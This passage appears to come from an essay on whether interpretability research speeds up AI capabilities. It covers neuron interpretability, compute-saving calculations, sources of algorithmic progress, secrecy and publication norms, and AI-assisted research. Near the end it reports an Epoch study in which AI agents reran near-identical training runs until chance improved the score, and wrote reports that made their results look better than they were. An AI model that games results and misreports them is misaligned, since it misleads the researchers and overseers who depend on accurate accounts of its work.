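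This tenfold figure isn't directly comparable with the 100- to 1,000-fold figure for weight-sparse models. Nobody has to use the reconstruction to serve customers, so the missing performance measures what researchers fail to see. The experiment also replaced the activity at only one layer and didn't simplify the computation between layers. Still, in both cases the version people could read was much weaker than the model they wanted to understand.

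### Ordinary neurons may be clearer than they looked

In autumn 2026 several researchers argued that the field had underestimated ordinary neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B (each neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand 2 to 4%. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure.

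Nick Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, thinks researchers often mistook related meanings for unrelated ones. In his example, a neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

He also retrained InceptionV1, the image classifier in which he and Chris Olah had found one of the best-known examples of superposition. He kept the training data and model size the same but added ordinary architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100%.

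If this result holds more widely, it reverses Casper's pattern, because changes that engineers made for performance also made the network more readable. It gives some support to the idea that understanding and capability rise together, but the engineering improvements came first, and the result doesn't show that interpretability research suggested them. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure is partly a matter of judgement, since it depends on how many weak activations one counts and how broadly one defines a single job.

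Anthropic published supporting evidence in November. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but the neuron added "John" to the output in both cases. A researcher who looked only at the inputs, as the SoLU evaluators did, could easily call such a neuron uninterpretable.

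In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions, so this doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have only one meaning. They also found that changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, though those neurons generally represented related concepts.

Earlier support came from outside Goodfire and Anthropic. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that feed-forward neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. If so, researchers may often be able to avoid the extra dictionary and its reconstruction error.

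Weak activations remain a problem, as they were for SoLU. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, raised the loss by 2.9%, an effect it calls modest. But if the original loss were 2.0, this would be a rise of nearly 0.06. In the SoLU experiments, a change of 0.01 corresponded to about 5% of a model's size. By that very rough conversion, removing the weak activations raises the loss about as much as making the model a quarter smaller.

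The experiment also left out the shared expert, a group of neurons that the model uses for every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on LessWrong, calculates that with those neurons included, the model must keep 12% of its active neurons to stay within the same 2.9% limit, compared with 7.8% in the original test. The reply also extends the measurement to 23 open models, and finds that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These measurements don't test whether each neuron has one main job.

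Even if every neuron were easy to understand, explaining a whole model would still take a lot of work. Elhage and colleagues warned in 2022 that labelling every neuron in a large model would not explain the model as a whole unless researchers also found a way to organise the labels. Goodfire now uses AI agents to write the descriptions. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues used the descriptions to simulate neurons they had switched off, which reversed 73% of the repairable damage. If agents can also describe whole circuits, developers may be able to keep their strongest designs and spend the extra compute on interpreting them.

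## How much progress can be credited to interpretability, and what is kept private

Several of the design changes described so far saved compute, and interpretability played some part in a few of them. Nobody knows both how much compute any real change saved and how long other engineers would have taken to find it, but a hypothetical example shows how the two numbers combine.

### A worked calculation

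Suppose, purely for illustration, that an interpretability finding leads to a design change that saves 10% of training compute, and that engineers would otherwise have found the change a year later. A developer that uses 100 units of training compute a year saves 10 units. After that year the finding deserves no further credit, because the developer would have had the change anyway. For a saving $s$, a yearly budget $C$ and a lead of $T$ years, the counterfactual contribution is

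$$s \times C \times T$$

One can also convert the saving into time. If better methods normally make training $g$ times as efficient each year, a saving of $s$ puts a developer ahead by

$$\frac{-\ln(1-s)}{\ln g}\ \text{years}$$

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that $g$ was about 2.1 between 2012 and 2023. An earlier study by Ho and colleagues put it at 2.83. At those rates, a 10% saving is equivalent to between 37 and 52 days of progress. The developer can train models five to seven weeks earlier than it otherwise could, and this head start lasts for a year.

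| Saving in training compute | Units saved if found 3 months early | Units saved if found 1 year early | Units saved if found 3 years early | Head start while the lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.25 | 1 | 3 | 4 to 5 days |
| 10% | 2.5 | 10 | 30 | 5 to 7 weeks |
| 30% | 7.5 | 30 | 90 | 4 to 6 months |

The table assumes a constant budget. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. If the developer's budget grew that fast, a 10% saving found three years early would be worth 219 units instead of 30, with most of that coming in the third year.

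Interpretability also rarely deserves full credit. If the team would have had a one in four chance of skipping the experiment without the interpretability finding, interpretability's expected contribution in the main example falls from 10 units to 2.5.

The lead time is usually the hardest number to estimate. For KV shifting attention, it would be zero if every developer had acted on the results of Google's 2021 automated search. Most didn't, so it might be long. The answer depends on what engineers would otherwise have noticed, which can't be determined from publication dates.

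The calculation also leaves out what a developer does with the spare compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

$$(\text{research labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

If the 10% saving applies to research experiments too, the same computers can run 11% more of them. Since $1.11^{0.45}$ is about 1.05, progress would be about 5% faster. Over a year this would add roughly 18 days of progress, which the developer would keep even after everyone else has the change. So the lasting effect could be about half as large as the temporary one, if Greenblatt's exponents are roughly right.

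### Where algorithmic progress came from

Gundlach and colleagues studied which changes made training more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They retrained small transformers with individual modern components removed or replaced, and measured how much more compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Activation functions and position encodings made little difference. Normalisation and the choice of optimiser mattered more, but each cut the compute needed by less than half.

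The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, the separate gains would make a modern transformer 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the recurrent network that was standard before 2017, but it was 7.9 times as efficient. Even with generous allowances for better data, tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs, the total gain was less than 100-fold, whereas Ho and colleagues had estimated 22,000-fold.

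The main reason seems to be that some improvements help more in larger training runs. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of loss, but 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the larger training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues credit the move to transformers with a factor of 352. Another factor of 3.7 came from the Chinchilla scaling law of 2022, which showed that developers had been making models too large for the amount of data they used. The smaller changes contributed a factor of 2.6. Together these multiply to about 3,360, and the first two account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale.

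The two leading sources of progress, the transformer and the Chinchilla scaling law, did not come from interpretability. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 for translation, years before anyone reverse engineered its circuits. DeepMind found the Chinchilla law by fitting curves to the losses of many trained models. The smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined didn't come from interpretability either.

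The study's factor of 352 is very uncertain because it depends heavily on extrapolation from transformers with at most 29 million parameters. Ho and colleagues' total is 6.5 times the study's. The gap could come from better data, errors in the extrapolation or many small innovations that the study didn't cover. Interpretability could have contributed to some of those innovations. But a change that cut training compute by a third, a factor of 1.5, would equal only 5% of the 3,360-fold gain on the same logarithmic scale.

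A more serious limitation is that the study stops in 2023, before hybrid models and gated attention reached large released models, and counts only the operations used in training. The clearest savings from research on attention sinks and retrieval heads were in the memory and time needed to run a finished model, which a study of training compute doesn't measure. The study therefore can't show that interpretability has contributed nothing since 2023.

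### Why a small insight could still matter

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations in training, and public estimates have typically been too high. An outside assessment, *My picture of the present in AI*, guesses that algorithmic progress accounts for perhaps 60 or 80% of overall progress.

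If better methods produce most of AI's improvement, a field that regularly supplies usable ideas could affect the pace, even when each idea is small. A better idea about attention heads would hardly matter if the improvement had come mainly from companies buying more chips. Ten changes that each save 10% of compute would together cut it to 35% of what it was, which is about a year of progress at Ho and colleagues' rate. The savings would probably overlap, though, and if they overlapped as much as those in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the same reduction would take about fifteen changes.

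A change can also become more valuable as training runs grow. Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, in which a mixture-of-experts design is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary model at $10^{20}$ operations and 4 times as efficient at $10^{25}$. The design would be worth about a month in the small run and 16 months in the large one, using the time formula above and Ho and colleagues' rate. A circuit-inspired design that does little in a small model may therefore still help in a large one. Allen-Zhu's Canon layers, for example, gave almost no benefit in shorter training runs but a clear benefit in long ones.

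But Kaplan was describing total progress and didn't identify the methods responsible. A few very large improvements could account for most of it, as they did before 2023. He also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test ideas. A promising experiment suggested by an interpretability finding still has to compete for that compute with every other promising experiment.

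### What companies keep to themselves

Kaplan's article includes a curve of Anthropic's pretraining loss over time, published in response to a similar curve from OpenAI. Kaplan notes that companies rarely share such data. The curve shows how quickly the base models improved, but if an interpretability finding had lowered the loss by 0.01, outsiders couldn't separate that gain from the rest of the improvement.

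In his 2023 comment that no research area is automatically safe to publish, Olah also said that Anthropic has a formal review of difficult cases for "infohazards," meaning information that could do harm if it spread. He declined to detail what the company considers safe to publish because he thought doing so would be irresponsible. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the review has held back any interpretability findings, or how many.

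In autumn 2026, Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, access to internal data on how quickly its own research was advancing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is consistent with Olah's account, but the assessment wasn't about interpretability, and a company that cared only about its competitive position would also have withheld the information.

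People who follow the field disagree about how likely companies are to use interpretability findings privately. Some think any team inside a company that sells models will feel pressure to produce results its colleagues can use, even if nobody orders it to. Others think interpretability teams choose their own research almost freely, and that companies influence them mainly through hiring and culture. Anthropic's 2022 study of repeated data is some evidence that interpretability and pretraining researchers work together, but Anthropic published it, so it isn't evidence of a hidden gain.

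The public record can also make interpretability look more useful than it was. Academics who design a new architecture benefit from a good explanation of why it should work, and the H3 paper overstated the induction-head finding it relied on. Companies have an incentive to keep quiet, which can make interpretability look less useful than it was. These two errors don't necessarily cancel out, because published and private designs may differ a lot in importance. An evaluator with the access METR had could get much better evidence than citations by asking which recent design changes began with an interpretability finding and how much each one reduced loss.

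### Proposals for publishing

In 2023 Hobbhahn and Chan proposed that researchers publish in stages. They would share findings widely if these had little potential to improve models, and first with a small number of trusted people and organisations if the potential was high.

In the worked example, holding back the 10% improvement for six months would cut the acceleration from 10 units to 5, provided nobody else found the change in the meantime. The delay would reduce the acceleration by much less if the trusted organisations included the companies that train the largest models and those companies used the finding. Safety researchers outside the trusted organisations would also have to wait for it.

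Somebody would also have to recognise the potential in advance, which can be hard. A reviewer in 2022 might reasonably have thought that Anthropic's smeared keys, tested mainly in one- and two-layer models, posed little risk, but two years later Baichuan built nearly the same thing into a 19-billion-parameter model.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, prefers a closed network. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, he proposes that researchers from different organisations commit to not using their understanding to advance capabilities, and share freely with one another. He supports interpretability research and guessed in 2023 that it was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But he expects that if the field makes enough progress to matter, it will find serious capability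 improvements before it can make AI safe, and will then have to work in private.

Soares concedes that closing the research would slow it down and make it harder for the field to grow. He also thinks stopping people from publishing direct capabilities research is much more important. Keeping findings private is also difficult because many of the most experienced interpretability researchers work for AI companies. A researcher can promise not to pass on a finding, but can't easily forget it when a colleague asks why a training run is failing. One reader suggested legally binding confidentiality agreements and central lists of trusted people, and accepted that this would make research less efficient. Another worried that if only cautious researchers hold back, the people least worried about alignment will build the fastest-developing systems.

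Supporters of open publication argue that far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability, so a paper that helps interpretability researchers a lot and everyone else a little may improve the balance between the two fields. They also argue that academics will publish something anyway, and open research gives them a reason to choose interpretability. Critics reply that academics may then choose the interpretability projects most useful to capabilities researchers, because those bring the most prestige.

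The best argument for openness seems to come from a commenter on Soares's post. If interpretability needs good software, it needs thousands of users to report faults and make small improvements, as they did for the tools engineers use to train networks. The commenter thought people who favour secrecy tend to imagine that one big insight will solve interpretability instead. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily and did so.

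Under the time formula above, advancing capabilities by six months would require saving about 30 to 40% of training compute. Researchers haven't firmly traced a saving that large to interpretability, so past papers probably had a smaller effect than the commenter was willing to accept. But the good software the commenter wanted in exchange doesn't exist yet either, and tools that let every engineer find faults inside a model could speed up development more than any paper has.

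People disagree less about results with an obvious use in model design. Some defenders of openness would withhold such results, and object only to general caution about the whole field, which they compare to physicists refusing to publish because physics could help somebody build a bomb. Their critics answer that the scientists who first studied nuclear fission weren't trying to build weapons. Still, delaying results with a specific and testable use in design, while publishing the rest, would keep most of the benefits of openness, though it would not prevent surprises like smeared keys.

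### When AI systems do the research

Another commenter on Soares's post had heard an argument that larger models would make trial and error too expensive, and that capabilities researchers would then turn to interpretability for ideas. To use a finding from an interpretability paper, an engineer has to read the paper, think of a design change, write the code, run small tests and then try the change at scale. If AI agents can do the reading, coding and small tests, a company could follow up many findings that its staff would never have had time for.

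METR's assessment is the best public evidence on how much AI speeds up research at a leading company. METR spent 11 weeks on it and interviewed about 15 employees. Its central conclusion is that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

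METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance, which is the claim critics dispute most. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more compute for their experiments. Once he counts that compute separately, AI's share falls below half. The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the speed-up may instead reflect Anthropic gaining from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's progress on an index of many benchmarks roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025.

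*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI, tested whether agents could invent a training method on their own. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each received 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to improve on. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It came from a recent paper that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of that technique's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after the researchers allowed for its slower training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reports made the results look better than they were.

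Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training also failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest, with a partial reimplementation. Fable 5.1 tried the technique but abandoned it after several failed experiments. An explanation of a circuit is usually a much vaguer hint than a paper that sets out a complete method, so if agents can't reliably reproduce a method they know, they probably can't yet turn a circuit into a better architecture without help. However, Epoch tested only one technique, and its researchers say recent models do far better than those of a year earlier.

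Neither METR nor Epoch measured how much interpretability contributed. METR didn't report how much of Anthropic's progress came from it, and Epoch didn't give its agents any interpretability findings to work from. The two results are compatible, because agents can make human researchers much faster before the agents can do a whole project alone.

If the pace of discovery doubled in the worked example, engineers might find the 10% improvement after six months instead of a year, so the interpretability finding would save 5 units instead of 10. The head start would also shrink to about three weeks, from between five and seven, because everyone would be advancing faster. Each finding would then deserve less credit, although companies would probably use more of them. A six-month delay before publication would prevent all of the acceleration in this example, but it would also keep the finding from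 outside safety researchers while models improved as much as they used to in a year.
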